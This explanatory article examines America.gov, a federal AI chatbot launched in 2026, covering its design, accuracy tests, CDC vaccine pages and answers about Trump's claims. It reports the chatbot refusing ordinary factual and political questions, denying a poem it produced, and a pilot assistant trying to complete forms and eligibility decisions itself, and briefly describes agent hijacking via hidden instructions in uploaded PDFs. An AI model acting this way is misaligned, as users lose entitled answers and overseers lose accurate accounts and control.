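# Privacy, trust and accuracy concerns about the America.gov AI chatbot

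## What America.gov is and what it promises

America.gov is a US federal government website where an AI chatbot answers questions about public services. President Donald Trump unveiled it at an event in Washington, D.C., on 29 September 2026 and signed Executive Order 14432 the same day. The order makes the site the single online entry point for a range of federal services, and is meant to save people from searching thousands of separate agency websites. For example, someone who needs a new Social Security card can type the request in ordinary words, and the chatbot replies with an answer and links to official pages.

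Early reviewers found the site useful, but they and others questioned whether its answers are accurate, whether they stay independent of the administration that runs the site, where the personal details people enter end up, and whether it is wise to handle whole transactions through a chatbot. Much of that debate depends on what the site can do today, which is much less than officials plan.

### The site at launch

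The homepage is little more than a text box. *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026) compares it to ChatGPT and Claude and lists tasks it covers, such as registering to vote, changing an address, buying a national park pass and comparing Medicare plans. Visitors don't need an account. *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that they can also speak a question in English, Spanish or French, or upload a PDF. The upload feature is meant for people with questions about a document they received from an agency.

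The chatbot cannot file anything on a user's behalf. In Oberoi's example, if a user asks about Social Security retirement benefits, it explains how early a person can apply, where to apply and what information to have ready. Five weeks after the launch, FedScoop's *Next up for America.gov?* (2026) still described the site as "mainly a switchboard".

The chatbot turns away some questions. Scribner tried one that the site suggests, about how to invest in a child's future. The chatbot first declined to give investment, tax or legal advice, then mentioned some methods that families use, including Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children named after the president. The White House had promised in a press release that Americans could ask "any question" and get an up-to-date answer, which overstated what the chatbot did on its first day.

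The site itself also says that it "turns 29,000 websites into one", that every answer comes from official government websites with links to the originals, and that third parties never influence the accuracy of the answers. The 29,000 figure describes how much material the system can search, but the system still has to find the right page. The site describes itself as politically neutral and offers no campaign or party information. It also gives visitors the usual advice to double-check anything important.

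### Who built it, who runs it and whose models it uses

The National Design Studio, a White House team of engineers, designers and product leaders, built America.gov. Joe Gebbia, a co-founder of Airbnb, leads the government's design work as U.S. Chief Design Officer. FedScoop's *Trump launches AI-fueled America.gov in bid to tie government services together* (2026) reported that Trump named Edward Coristine as the lead engineer. Coristine came from DOGE, the government efficiency group that Elon Musk founded. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the federal government's property and technology, operates the site and hosts its infrastructure.

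The studio had put AI in front of the public before America.gov. Its earlier work includes a site for federal employees' retirements and 250.gov, a guide to the country's 250th anniversary. In a May 2026 essay, the National Design Studio explained that 250.gov started with pages, navigation and search, and that the team then made AI part of the interface so that visitors would get results they could act on directly. America.gov applies much the same idea to Medicare and passports, where errors are more serious than in a guide to anniversary events.

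Critics have reported problems with the code and accessibility of the studio's earlier sites. Accessibility means whether people can use a page with, for instance, only a keyboard or software that reads the screen aloud. The studio said in February 2026 that it treats accessibility "not as a compliance exercise, but as a core design responsibility". Federal law does require agencies to make their websites usable by people with disabilities, however. The reports about earlier sites are a reason to test America.gov, but they don't show whether it has the same problems.

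The language models that write the site's answers come from outside the studio. Gebbia told CNBC on launch day that the site runs on Google's Gemini and on Grok, from Musk's company xAI. Google has confirmed its involvement, but the launch coverage relies on Gebbia's word for the use of Grok. In *Google is a technology partner for the launch of America.gov*, Kelly (2026) wrote that the aim is to help 100 million people reach federal services faster with Gemini. Scribner noted that the site does not prominently identify its models.

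How the government bought the models was unclear at launch. FedScoop asked the White House about the contracts and got no immediate answer. The question matters because one of Musk's companies is a supplier, and Trump, in the same speech, thanked Musk as the person who first envisioned transforming government through technology. None of this is evidence that anyone tilted an answer, but outsiders cannot yet check the promise about third parties against a contract.

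### How a chatbot of this kind produces an answer

A language model on its own writes from patterns it learned from a very large body of text that ends at some date, so it would be unreliable on details such as this month's passport fees. Builders of reference chatbots therefore usually add retrieval, in which software finds relevant pages and gives them to the model to answer from. This process has four steps, and an error can enter at any of them. Suppose a 20-year-old whose only passport dates from age 12 asks, "How do I renew my passport?" The State Department does not renew passports issued before the holder turned 16, so this person has to apply again on form DS-11, which is for first-time applicants and others who do not qualify for renewal.

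The process starts with the prompt, which is whatever the user types, says or uploads. Speech software can mishear a spoken question, and text extraction can garble a scanned letter. More often, users leave out details because they don't know they matter. The 20-year-old in our example has no reason to mention being 12 when the old passport arrived. A good system might ask, but America.gov's advice leaves it to the user to supply such details: "The more specific you get, the better we answer".

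Next, retrieval selects pages. In a common design, software has already split the pages into short passages and converted each one into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Passages on similar topics get similar embeddings. The software then computes an embedding for the prompt and picks the passages whose embeddings are closest to it, often using keyword matching as well. This method measures only similarity of topic, so a prompt containing the word "renew" retrieves pages about renewal and may miss the page on DS-11. Retrieval can also return a page that is out of date or that covers a different programme with a similar name.

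Then the language model writes. Its input holds the prompt, the selected passages and some standing instructions from the builders. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), software picks one, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. If q is the prompt together with the instructions, d the retrieved passages and w₁ … wₙ the tokens of the answer, then

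P(w₁ … wₙ | q, d) = P(w₁ | q, d) × P(w₂ | q, d, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | q, d, w₁ … wₙ₋₁).

The passages enter the calculation only as d. They make text that agrees with them more probable, often much more, but the calculation does not rule out a sentence they do not support. A statement that neither the model's sources nor the facts support, such as an invented deadline, is usually called a hallucination. Not every mistake is one. If the model faithfully repeats an old fee from an old page, the fault lies in the page or in the retrieval, and a better model would not fix it. An answer can also mislead the user by leaving out an exception, even if each sentence is accurate. For the 20-year-old, an answer that correctly gives the $130 renewal fee is $35 short, because DS-11 applicants pay an extra charge.

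Last, the system attaches links. Either the model marks which passage it used for each sentence, or separate software matches them afterwards. Both methods can link a sentence to a page that does not support it. In the passport case, the link could lead to a real State Department page on renewals, and the government address would make the advice look more reliable than it is. Links help readers who open them and know what to look for, but this reader would have to notice the line about age.

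### What is public about the design

Officials have published that America.gov takes a prompt and returns an answer with links to government pages. Gebbia has named the models, and the privacy notice above the chat mentions outside AI providers. Officials have not published whether America.gov uses retrieval to produce its answers, but that is a fairly safe inference.

At the launch, Gebbia said the tool was "trained specifically on one official source of truth", meaning the US government. He most likely meant that it was instructed to answer from government sources, since Gemini and Grok are general-purpose models that bring knowledge from training material far beyond government websites. Gebbia also told the audience that changes to government websites reach America.gov immediately, FedScoop reported. Software that fetches pages afresh can do that, or nearly, but retraining a large model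 after every edit to an agency's page is not feasible. "Immediately" may be a little loose too, since the privacy notice allows the site to cache responses for up to two hours.

The launch statements and the coverage of them do not explain how the system ranks pages, which of the two models handles which question, or whether anything checks a finished answer against its sources before the user sees it. They also give no error rate, so outsiders have had to run their own tests of America.gov. The National Design Studio evidently knows about such testing, since it filed its essay on 250.gov under "Evals", the industry term for systematic tests of an AI system.

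### The timetable

Officials presented the September version as a first phase. According to the site, people will be able "to complete forms, applications, renewals all in one place" by early 2027. Gebbia gave the example of a name change after marriage, in which the user would submit the documents and track progress without leaving America.gov. *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door* (Robles, 2026) reports that the executive order requires agencies to integrate many of their services with the site. Users will sign in through Login.gov, the government's shared identity-checking service.

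Passports come first. At the launch, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that Americans would be able to apply for a first passport entirely online "starting next year", according to IANS's *First US passport to go fully online* (2026). Until then, first-time applicants had to appear in person at a post office, library or similar place. By early November, the planned start had moved up to December 2026, according to a FedScoop report on an interview with Mary Bati, the studio's chief information officer. Bati's schedule would give the "vast majority of Americans" the option by the end of 2027.

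A narrow form of the first step was then scheduled to begin before December. On 13 November Dille (2026), in *State Department to pilot online passport applications for first-time applicants*, reported that the pilot would be accessible through America.gov. The next day Sanchez (2026), in *New Online Passport Application Process for Newly Naturalized Cubans Starts Monday*, summarised the official notice, under which the pilot was to open on Monday 16 November 2026 and run until 20 November 2027. Both articles predate the opening, so they establish only a scheduled start. As of 5 December, it remains unconfirmed that applications have gone through.

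At first, only two groups of adults living in the United States qualify. The first is naturalised citizens applying for a first passport with a Certificate of Naturalization. The second is people who once held a valid passport but cannot use the renewal form, a group that would include the 20-year-old above. People who would prove their citizenship with a US birth certificate, as most native-born applicants do, have to wait for a later phase, so Bati's "vast majority" depends on that phase.

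People who do qualify can complete part of the passport application on America.gov itself. According to Sanchez, applicants answer questions there to check their eligibility, prove their identity at Login.gov, and return to America.gov to check their details and upload a photograph. They also record a video of themselves swearing that the information is true. A passport agent at the State Department reviews the video and the other material before the application proceeds. Bati likewise said in the November interview that the studio and the chatbot are not "adjudicating passports", and that America.gov is a "doorway" to a process that the State Department runs. An error in the eligibility questions could still turn away an eligible person, or let someone start an application that will fail later.

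The department's record suggests some caution about the dates. According to Federal News Network's *Passport demand is ‘magnitudes’ higher, but State Dept isn’t seeing backlogs* (2025), it spent more than a decade trying unsuccessfully to put passport renewals online before it ran a pilot in 2022 and opened the service fully in September 2024. Renewals took about two years to go from pilot to general use, even though the government had already checked those applicants once. Bati's schedule allows roughly one year for first passports, whose applicants have not been checked before, though the experience with renewals may well make the work quicker. The site gives no agency-by-agency dates for the other forms and applications due in early 2027.

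## TechRadar's hands-on review

In *I tried America.gov, the new AI-powered front door to the US government*, published the day after the launch, TechRadar's Eric Hal Schwartz worried more about the plan for forms and applications than about the chatbot. He called the site useful but was not sure he trusted "where this is going". He suspected that almost anyone who has dealt with the federal government would immediately see the appeal of saying what they want to get done and letting the software work out which office handles it. The current version, a large box for questions in ordinary language, struck him as familiar. But plans for the site extend to passports, Medicare, Social Security and government jobs, which the review warns "will require a lot more trust".

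This implies that asking the chatbot a question takes fairly little trust and that letting it handle a transaction takes much more. Both claims are plausible but need some qualification.

### The case for a single site

*Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) quotes Trump complaining at the launch about an "endless maze of tens of thousands of terrible government websites" and more than 10,000 forms. The complaint has some merit, since someone who moves house may have to give the new address separately to the Postal Service, the IRS and the Social Security Administration. A person who doesn't know that the IRS has a form for this is unlikely to search for it. A chatbot that can take "I'm moving to Ohio next month" and list the agencies to notify is useful even if it never files anything.

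Huxiu's *America.gov与政务智能体的重大考验* (2026), a Chinese-language article credited to Ron Schmelzer, likewise welcomes a plain-language site for people who spend hours deciphering forms, looking for the right agency or submitting the same information repeatedly. Today's chatbot can help people understand forms and find the right agency, but they will still have to resubmit information unless agencies connect their services to the site, which is the part of the plan that Schwartz is wary of.

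In *Trump Airbnb-ifies Government Services with AI-Powered America.gov*, Dellinger (2026) ridiculed the chatbot but conceded that the idea was not terrible in theory and that the site did seem to work. This was a first impression, though, and the chatbot was unavailable by the time the article appeared.

### How much trust a question needs

Users need little trust in the chatbot if they use its answers only to find official pages. Someone who asks where to replace a Social Security card, and relies on the agency's page for instructions, loses a minute or two if the chatbot's link is wrong.

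Acting on the chatbot's answer without checking it takes more trust. If the answer is wrong, the 20-year-old with a childhood passport, from the earlier example, might fill in the wrong form and send the wrong fee. Worse, someone who reads that they don't qualify for a benefit may never apply, so no official ever sees the case. The trust a question needs therefore depends largely on whether the user checks the answer, and many people will come to the site to avoid reading agency pages.

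Knowing what the tool does badly helps users. The New Zealand government piloted its own AI assistant, and dns.govt.nz's *Lessons unlocked* reports that people who understand an assistant's strengths and weaknesses are more likely to use it confidently and responsibly. Overly long or inconsistent answers made users less confident, so the team added answer templates, embedded links and relevance filters. These make an assistant easier to use and check, but a consistent format can also make a wrong answer look dependable.

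### Why a transaction needs more

An error in a transaction can end up in an official record. Huxiu points out that if software submits the wrong information or misses a deadline, the citizen has to go through a tedious correction process, the kind of work the site was supposed to remove.

Transactions also involve more steps. If software completes each step correctly 99% of the time, and errors at different steps are independent, it completes a ten-step application without an error about 90% of the time. At 95% per step, the figure falls to about 60%. Real errors are not independent, and a good form catches some of them, so these numbers are only illustrative. Still, an error rate that is tolerable in a question-answering tool could be far too high for one that files applications.

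Security is also a concern. Huxiu reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has identified "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in a legitimate document to take control of the AI system that reads it. America.gov already accepts PDFs. A malicious file could probably do little more than distort an answer today, because the chatbot cannot submit anything, but a hijacked system with permission to submit forms or change records could do serious damage.

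Stan (2026) reports in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* that the executive order covers online services with more than 100,000 users a year, except IRS tax filing, the Department of War and the intelligence agencies. The order gives the Office of Management and Budget 90 days, until 28 December, to tell agencies how to connect.

But these risks mostly concern AI agents, systems that carry out tasks themselves, and a transaction on America.gov doesn't have to involve one. The chatbot could lead the user to an ordinary online form, which rejects an impossible date of birth, asks everyone the same questions and shows the entries before the user submits them. Such a form may well be more reliable than the chatbot's answers. The passport pilot is much closer to this design, with fixed stages and a passport agent who reviews the material. Huxiu acknowledges that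 the order is mainly about access and connecting data, but infers from this that AI agents will follow. It adds that the government has shown it can handle conversational search but has not yet shown it can handle large-scale autonomous services.

According to dns.govt.nz, the assistant in New Zealand's pilot worked well as a guide but sometimes tried to handle transactions itself, for example by filling out forms or determining whether users met eligibility criteria. The team concluded that an assistant should guide people to transactional tools and not replace them. America.gov's builders would need to enforce that limit in software, for instance by giving the language model no way to submit anything.

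Schwartz's second claim clearly holds for an AI agent, but less clearly for a conventional form reached through a chatbot. People must still prove who they are and hand over personal information in either kind of transaction, which they don't have to do to ask about opening hours.

Dellinger also argues that people should not trust the site because the administration behind it is cutting services and demonising people who apply for welfare. Better software would not resolve this objection. If officials want fewer people to claim benefits, even an accurate chatbot could make claiming harder, for example by saying little about a programme unless users ask for it by name. Reviewers have not shown that America.gov does this. They could find out by describing a person's circumstances to the chatbot without naming a programme and checking which ones it mentions.

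Neither objection is a strong reason to avoid the site today. People can use the chatbot to find the right agency, check the page it links to, and decide whether to use the planned services once they exist.

### The investment question and the Minecraft poem

In another early trial, the Axios test, the chatbot refused to answer Scribner on a question the site itself suggested, about investing for a child. The refusal looks odd for that reason, but the distinction behind it is sound, since explaining what an account is differs from telling a particular parent to open one. The language model was most likely following a standing instruction against personal advice, which was hardly needed for this question.

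The Trump Accounts in the rest of the reply are a federal programme, so a system that answers from government pages would be expected to mention them. One reply cannot show whether it favours them over older ways of saving. A tester would have to ask the question in many wordings and record how often each option comes up, and in what order.

In one odd early result, a Bluesky user, @eva.computer, typed "play Minecraft" and got back a long, dreamlike text about the federal government, reworked from the poem that the Irish writer Julian Gough wrote for the end of the video game. The "player" became a "constituent", and the names for the poem's mysterious speakers included "gods, demons, angels, the IRS". Engadget's *US government's new AI chatbot gives Minecraft's end poem a bureaucratic twist* (Dent, 2026) reported that the chatbot then denied having written the poem. According to Begeek's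 *America.gov hallucine et refuse de l’admettre* (2026), it kept denying this even when shown a PDF of the conversation. Begeek concluded that the tool was hallucinating, lying or both.

The poem looks like a joke that the builders put there on purpose, and it was almost certainly not a hallucination. *Trump's New America.gov Chatbot Seems to Drop Acid* (Pearl, 2026) reports that every user whom Gizmodo asked to try the prompt got the same text word for word. Language models normally vary their wording from one run to the next, especially over a text this long, whereas a programmer can easily attach a stored reply to a prompt. The site also has other hidden jokes. Begeek reports that typing "hotdog" turns the search bar into a hot dog, and that the Konami code, a button sequence from old video games, opens a 1980s mode.

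The denial is harder to explain, but separate software may have put the stored text on the screen, leaving the language model with no record of it when the user asked. In that case, "I did not write that" would be true of the model but not of America.gov as a whole. This is a guess about the design, but it would explain the behaviour without any intent to deceive. The user sees a single chatbot and cannot tell which part of the system produced which words. The chatbot's own account of what it said would be poor evidence for someone disputing a deadline it gave them last week, and a saved copy of the conversation would be much better.

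A joke on a government site may also reduce the site's credibility. The executive order calls for the AI behind America.gov to be "accurate, reliable, and transparent", and users who don't know Minecraft could reasonably think the site had broken. Pearl asked the White House why the joke was there and got no immediate reply.

### What a few prompts can show

A single bad answer proves that the site can produce one, but doesn't show how often it does. A run of good answers is limited evidence of a low error rate. If the true error rate is e, the chance of getting n correct answers in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 9.5%, a reviewer who asked 30 randomly chosen questions would have about a 5% chance of getting only correct answers. Most of the first reviews describe only a few prompts. In a larger trial for CBS News, *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*,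 Gounder asked 37 questions, all on one subject.

Reviewers also look for prompts that might embarrass the site or amuse readers, so their questions are not a random sample. @eva.computer also asked whether it is legal to marry an eagle, which the chatbot declined to answer. Such prompts work well for finding clumsy refusals and hidden jokes but poorly for finding mundane errors, such as last year's fee or a missing exception. A reviewer would notice those errors only by checking the answer against the agency's current rules.

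The site's responses also change over time. Within hours of the launch, it began declining some political questions it had answered that morning, so testers need to date their results and, ideally, repeat their tests. To measure the error rate properly, they would need a fixed set of questions that people actually ask, with answers checked in advance by agency staff. They would have to ask each question in several wordings and repeat the test after each update.

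Even that would miss mistakes that begin with the user, because testers who know the rules will supply details that someone like the 20-year-old leaves out. USAGov (2019), the federal team that helps people find government services, watched nine people try its pilot chatbot on scams and fraud. Nine people are far too few to measure an error rate, but watching ordinary users is a good way to find these omissions.

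## CBS News's test of the health answers

Dr. Céline Gounder, an internist and epidemiologist who specialises in infectious disease, asked America.gov 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health topics for CBS News. CBS published the results on 30 September, the day after the launch, and reported that some answers were right and others wrong.

America.gov promises answers "only from official government sources", and Gounder noted that its health answers cite agencies run by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS). On launch day Kennedy told a summit of his Make America Healthy Again movement that AI can give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". He expects AI to contradict officials who, for example, tell people that a vaccine prevents infection. A chatbot that answers only from official pages is poorly suited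 to contradicting officials or giving a second opinion, since a patient who doubts advice from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) could get an answer drawn from the CDC's own website.

### Matching a source and being right

A reviewer can check a health answer against the official page that the chatbot links to or against the medical evidence. On most questions the two agree. Where they disagree, the chatbot may repeat the page's error, or it may contradict the page and be correct, since Gemini and Grok were trained on far more than government websites.

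A little arithmetic shows why this matters for the design. Take a group of questions on one topic. Let a be the share of answers that match the official source, s the chance that the source is right, and r the chance that an answer which departs from the source is right anyway. If the model is no more likely to follow a good source than a bad one, the share of right answers is

a × s + (1 − a) × r.

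Making the chatbot follow its sources more closely improves its accuracy only if the sources are right more often than the model is without them. For passport fees, they almost certainly are. Suppose the State Department's page is right 99% of the time, and a model that ignores the page is right 30% of the time. If the chatbot follows the page 99% of the time instead of 90%, its share of right answers rises from about 92% to 98%. But suppose that on another topic the official page is right only 10% of the time, while the model, drawing on research in its training data, is right 80% of the time. The same change then cuts the share of right answers from 17% to about 11%. These figures are invented, but the direction of the effect depends only on whether the page or the model is right more often.

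A careful user may notice a hallucination by asking again, because the answer often changes. If the mistake is on the official page, the chatbot tends to repeat it every time, with a working link to a government address.

### The CDC page on vaccines and autism

Until November 2025, the CDC's page on autism and vaccines said that studies had found no link between the two. Drug Topics (2025) reported that on 19 November the agency replaced this with a statement that denying a link is not "evidence-based" because research has not ruled out the possibility that vaccines given to infants cause autism. The new page also said that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link. According to a CNN report carried by KVIA, Kennedy, a longtime anti-vaccine activist, directed the change.

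The evidence points firmly against a link between vaccines and autism. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest, cites a study of more than 650,000 children, in which those who received the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine were no more likely to develop autism than those who did not. It also cites a 2025 World Health Organization review that reached the same conclusion.

An HHS spokesman defended the new text as "gold standard, evidence-based science" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). On its page *Autism and Vaccines*, the CDC cites the Data Quality Act, which requires federal agencies to ensure the quality and objectivity of what they publish. The CDC argues that flatly denying a link between vaccines and autism goes further than the studies do.

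This argument has some merit, but not much. In *What are the facts on autism?*, the advocacy group Voices for Vaccines replies that science cannot prove a negative. A study of this kind yields a range of effects compatible with its data. Studying four times as many children roughly halves that range, but no study can reduce it to zero. By the CDC's new standard, the agency could not deny that bicycles cause autism. A narrower complaint, that researchers have studied MMR more thoroughly than some vaccines given earlier in infancy, would deserve consideration. It would justify a sentence about which vaccines need more study, but not telling parents that the general finding has no basis in evidence.

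Suppose a parent asks America.gov, "Do vaccines cause autism?" The following replies are made up to show the difference and do not come from Gounder's test.

The chatbot might reply that, according to the CDC, studies have not ruled out the possibility that vaccines cause autism. This matches the source and accurately reports the CDC's position, but it would give the parent a false picture of the evidence. The chatbot might instead reply that large studies have found no link, which is accurate but conflicts with the page's key points. A reply that research has shown vaccines to cause autism would be both false and unfaithful to the source, since even the rewritten page does not include that claim.

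A program that checks answers against the linked page would pass the first reply and might well flag the second. Human checkers could have the same problem. Having agency staff approve reference answers in advance is a sensible way to test a chatbot on passports, but on this question they would be approving their own department's wording.

The page also contradicts itself. When the CDC rewrote it, it kept the heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism*". According to Disability Scoop's *CDC Faces Renewed Criticism Over Stance On Autism, Vaccines* (2026), the asterisk led to a note that the heading remained only because of an agreement with Senator Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate's health committee. Retrieval software that splits pages into passages could pick up the heading without the note, or the key points without the heading. Two parents asking the same question could then get opposite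 answers, each with some support from the same page.

In late July 2026 the CDC edited the page again. The note no longer mentions Cassidy and now says that scientists "have not identified the root causes of autism". The CDC kept the sentence about what studies have not ruled out. The senator and the administration had in effect bargained over the page's text. Owermohle reported in *Vote on CDC nominee clinched with change to CDC's website* that Cassidy called the edit a "sign of good faith" as he announced support for the administration's nominee to lead the CDC.

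Helen Tager-Flusberg, who leads a coalition of more than 300 autism scientists, objected to the new note, telling Disability Scoop that researchers know a great deal about the causes, "primarily genetics". NOTUS reported in *The CDC’s Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism* that, after the July edit, the page still cited a 2010 study linking the hepatitis B vaccine to autism in boys, although the study's publisher had retracted it in May over "fundamental methodological flaws". The CDC presents the study as one that a 2014 government review considered reliable. A chatbot that summarised the passage accurately could therefore give a parent a retracted finding.

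### The case for using only official sources

There are still good reasons to restrict the chatbot to government sources. The government itself decides the answers to much of what people ask America.gov. The State Department sets the $130 fee for renewing a passport, for example, so a private website that gives another figure is wrong. An agency's page can be out of date, but no other source has more authority on these questions. However, no department can settle whether a vaccine causes a disease by publishing something about it.

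The rule also excludes a lot of unreliable material. A chatbot that searched the open web would have to tell the CDC's pages apart from those of people selling supplements. Official sources also give users a page to check and an agency to complain to. On autism, a chatbot tied to the CDC would have given the right answer at any time before 19 November 2025.

The best argument for the rule, in my judgment of the alternatives, is about who would get to make exceptions.

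If America.gov could overrule the CDC, the National Design Studio's engineers, who work for the White House, would most likely decide when. People who distrust Kennedy's influence over the CDC have little reason to prefer that arrangement. On this view, the agency that publishes a bad page should be the one to fix it.

### What happens when the source changes

The objection is that a single chatbot spreads an agency's mistakes further than the agency's own website did. Someone who searched the web for vaccines and autism in December 2025 would probably have seen the CDC's page beside news reports about the rewrite and statements from doctors. America.gov gives one answer, and its rule on sources excludes the doctors' statements. Gebbia has promised that agency edits will reach the chatbot immediately, which is welcome when a passport fee changes, but the promise also covers the edits made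 in November and July.

Policy changes reach the chatbot's answers the same way. In August 2026, Seitz and Armour reported in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* that the administration was working to carry out a new presidential order on childhood vaccines. Trump had publicly blamed the vaccines for a rise in autism, while Kennedy's own research had yet to produce evidence of a link. According to *Media Monitor*, Trump has also proposed splitting each vaccine into five smaller doses, which Voices for Vaccines warned would leave children without immunity. If an agency put such a schedule on its website, a chatbot would be right to report it when asked what the government recommends. But it would most likely give the same answer to a parent who asked which vaccines a child needs, which is a different question.

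The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that several former CDC officials already consider the agency's pages on vaccine safety untrustworthy. One of them, Daniel Jernigan, accused Kennedy of moving to "decision-based evidence making". Their warning is limited to particular subjects and is no reason to doubt the CDC on, say, how to store insulin. But America.gov's users can't easily tell which subjects are affected.

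The builders could reduce the problem without overruling anyone by having the chatbot give the date of the page it used and mention that the CDC reversed its position in November 2025. The chatbot could also use the research itself without leaving government websites, because the federal National Library of Medicine runs PubMed, a public index of medical studies. Official sources therefore include more than agency guidance, and the chatbot's answers depend heavily on which of them the software ranks first.

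### Realfood.gov and Grok

The same studio had earlier taken nearly the opposite approach with realfood.gov, the administration's website for its new dietary guidelines. In February 2026 the site displayed the invitation "Use Grok to get real answers about real food" and linked to Grok's public website. Government Executive's *Trump’s nutrition website directs users to Elon Musk’s Grok* reported that the wording changed after journalists questioned the administration. The new wording mentioned only "AI", but the link still led to Grok.

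Visitors could ask a few questions before Grok prompted them to sign up. xAI used their conversations to train its models unless they opted out or used a private mode, both of which required an account. A White House official said that people could use any AI model they liked and that Grok was an approved government tool. The administration did not say why it had chosen Grok, whether a contract covered the arrangement or what safeguards protected the accuracy of the answers. Critics also objected to the choice of Grok because it had recently produced sexualised images of women and apparent minors. Donald Moynihan, who studies public policy at the University of Michigan, argued that the link used public trust in government to find customers for Musk.

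When STAT News' *We tested the government's official new AI nutrition tool* asked how trustworthy the new food pyramid was, the tool answered that it was "a mixed bag". The government's website was therefore sending people to a chatbot that qualified the government's own advice. This is some evidence that a general-purpose chatbot can be more independent of its host than one tied to official pages, but it does not show that the tool's nutrition advice was sound. Alyssa Moran, a nutrition researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told STAT that such tools could offer cheap, convenient, personalised advice, but that they tend to repeat stereotypes about weight and need much more testing before the government promotes them.

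America.gov avoids some of these problems because visitors stay on a government website, need no account, and get answers with links to official pages. STAT found that Grok would evaluate the government's own work, which America.gov, at least by design, does not do.

### The limits of one expert's test

Gounder's 37 questions were enough to find faults in the chatbot's answers, but too few to measure precisely how common those faults are. Even if she had drawn the questions at random from everything people ask about health, the share of right answers would have a margin of error of up to 16 percentage points either way. Autism and vaccines are also among the subjects on which official pages are most disputed, so questions about them can test whether a source's faults reach the answers but are a poor guide to how the chatbot handles subjects such as flu symptoms.

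For comparison, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) describes a test of how well OpenAI's consumer health tool judges the urgency of patients' need for care. Clinicians wrote 60 cases across 21 fields of medicine, and the researchers ran each one under 16 conditions, for 960 responses. Varying the conditions let the researchers see what changed an answer as well as how often the answers were wrong. The most dangerous failures clustered at the extremes of urgency, a pattern that a few dozen assorted questions could easily miss.

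Testing a chatbot with an expert's questions may also overstate how well it works for the public. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* summarises a British experiment with 1,298 adults. The chatbots identified 95% of the conditions when researchers typed in complete descriptions of medical cases, but only 34% when ordinary people described the same cases in their own words. These people often left out details that the chatbot needed, and they did no better at choosing what to do than people using their usual sources, mostly search engines. The experiment tested diagnosis with other chatbots, so the size of the drop may not apply to America.gov, and newer models may be better at prompting users for missing details.

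Gounder, who marked the answers, had a public position on some of the subjects she tested. On 19 September she shared a set of videos titled *CBS News: debunking HHS Secretary anti-vaccine claims* (2026). She is also an editor-at-large at KFF Health News, which published Seitz and Armour's article. This hardly matters for the question of whether vaccines cause autism, because the research supports her view. But a second marker who didn't know which chatbot had written the answers would make the result harder to dismiss on questions where specialists disagree.

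It would also help to grade every answer separately on whether it matches the linked page and whether it is true. Answers that do not match the page are a problem for the people who run America.gov. If an answer matches the page but is false, the problem is the CDC's, and making the chatbot follow its sources more closely will not fix it.

CBS News tested the chatbot in its first day or so. The health answers may have changed since then, because the builders altered the chatbot or an agency altered a page. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) describes a change in the chatbot's political answers.

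## Answers about Donald Trump's claims that changed after launch

CNN fact-checker Daniel Dale asked America.gov about a series of Trump's claims on launch day, Tuesday 29 September, and the chatbot contradicted many of them. On Wednesday it declined to answer the same questions. Dale then wrote that the administration "appears to have changed" the chatbot so that it would no longer debunk the president, according to Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026).

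Other testers confirm that the answers changed, although they changed more than once and not for everybody. The claim that officials changed them to protect Trump is an inference. I think officials likely did change the answers, but that motive is unproven.

### The first answers

On Tuesday the chatbot gave Dale the certified result of the 2020 election, 306 electoral votes for Joe Biden and 232 for Trump, and told him there was no sign of widespread fraud. It rejected Trump's claim to have inherited the worst inflation in history, because the 12-month rate was 3% when he took office in January 2025. It also said that official data do not support Trump's figure of $21 trillion in investment, and that South Korea kept paying its share of the cost of US troops during Biden's presidency.

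Other outlets got similar answers that day. *Trump's New AI Website Says Biden Won 2020 Election* (Katz, 2026) relays Variety's finding that the chatbot named Biden as the winner and cited the National Archives, which keeps the official electoral count. When the Associated Press asked about a third term, the chatbot replied that the 22nd Amendment bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reports that the chatbot attributed recent warming largely to human emissions, although Trump has called climate change a hoax.

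Trump had claimed that "tens of thousands" of farms and ranches went bankrupt under Biden. The chatbot replied that there were 139 Chapter 12 farm bankruptcies in 2023, which Legum treats as a refutation. That figure covers only one year and only Chapter 12, the part of bankruptcy law written for family farmers, while some farms file under other chapters. Trump's claim still looks false, since the full number would have to be dozens of times higher for him to be right, but a careful answer would have mentioned these limits.

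At least one answer was wrong. Tech Times UK's *Trump's New AI Chatbot Challenges His Viral Claims* (2026) describes a screenshot in which the chatbot called Trump a "former president". The chatbot could have drawn on a page written between his two terms. So the builders had legitimate reasons to adjust the site on its first day.

### When the refusals came and went

The chatbot began refusing questions while Trump was still on stage. When AP asked about the 2020 election again, it replied that it couldn't answer "political questions". It gave the same reply when asked whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of a felony. The refusals had begun by 12:46 p.m. Eastern time, when an article by Scribner mentioned them.

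They were not universal, even that afternoon. Marc Elias, a Democratic election lawyer, spent part of the afternoon asking the chatbot about Trump's attacks on voting. In Democracy Docket's *Even Trump's AI won't back his election lies*, he describes its answers as more truthful than those of anyone working for Trump. Elias is a committed opponent of the president, but that gives him no obvious reason to invent the chatbot's answers.

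*Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) contains the fullest record of Wednesday's answers. At about 9:15 a.m. the chatbot refused to tell Lotz who had won the 2020 election, what happened at the Capitol on 6 January 2021 or where Barack Obama was born. It also refused to answer an editor in New Jersey, but told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden won. Another colleague, in Florida, found that the wording of a question could change the response. Asking for the official record did not reliably help, since the chatbot also refused a question about what is in government documents about 6 January.

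| Time (Eastern) | Question | Response | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|
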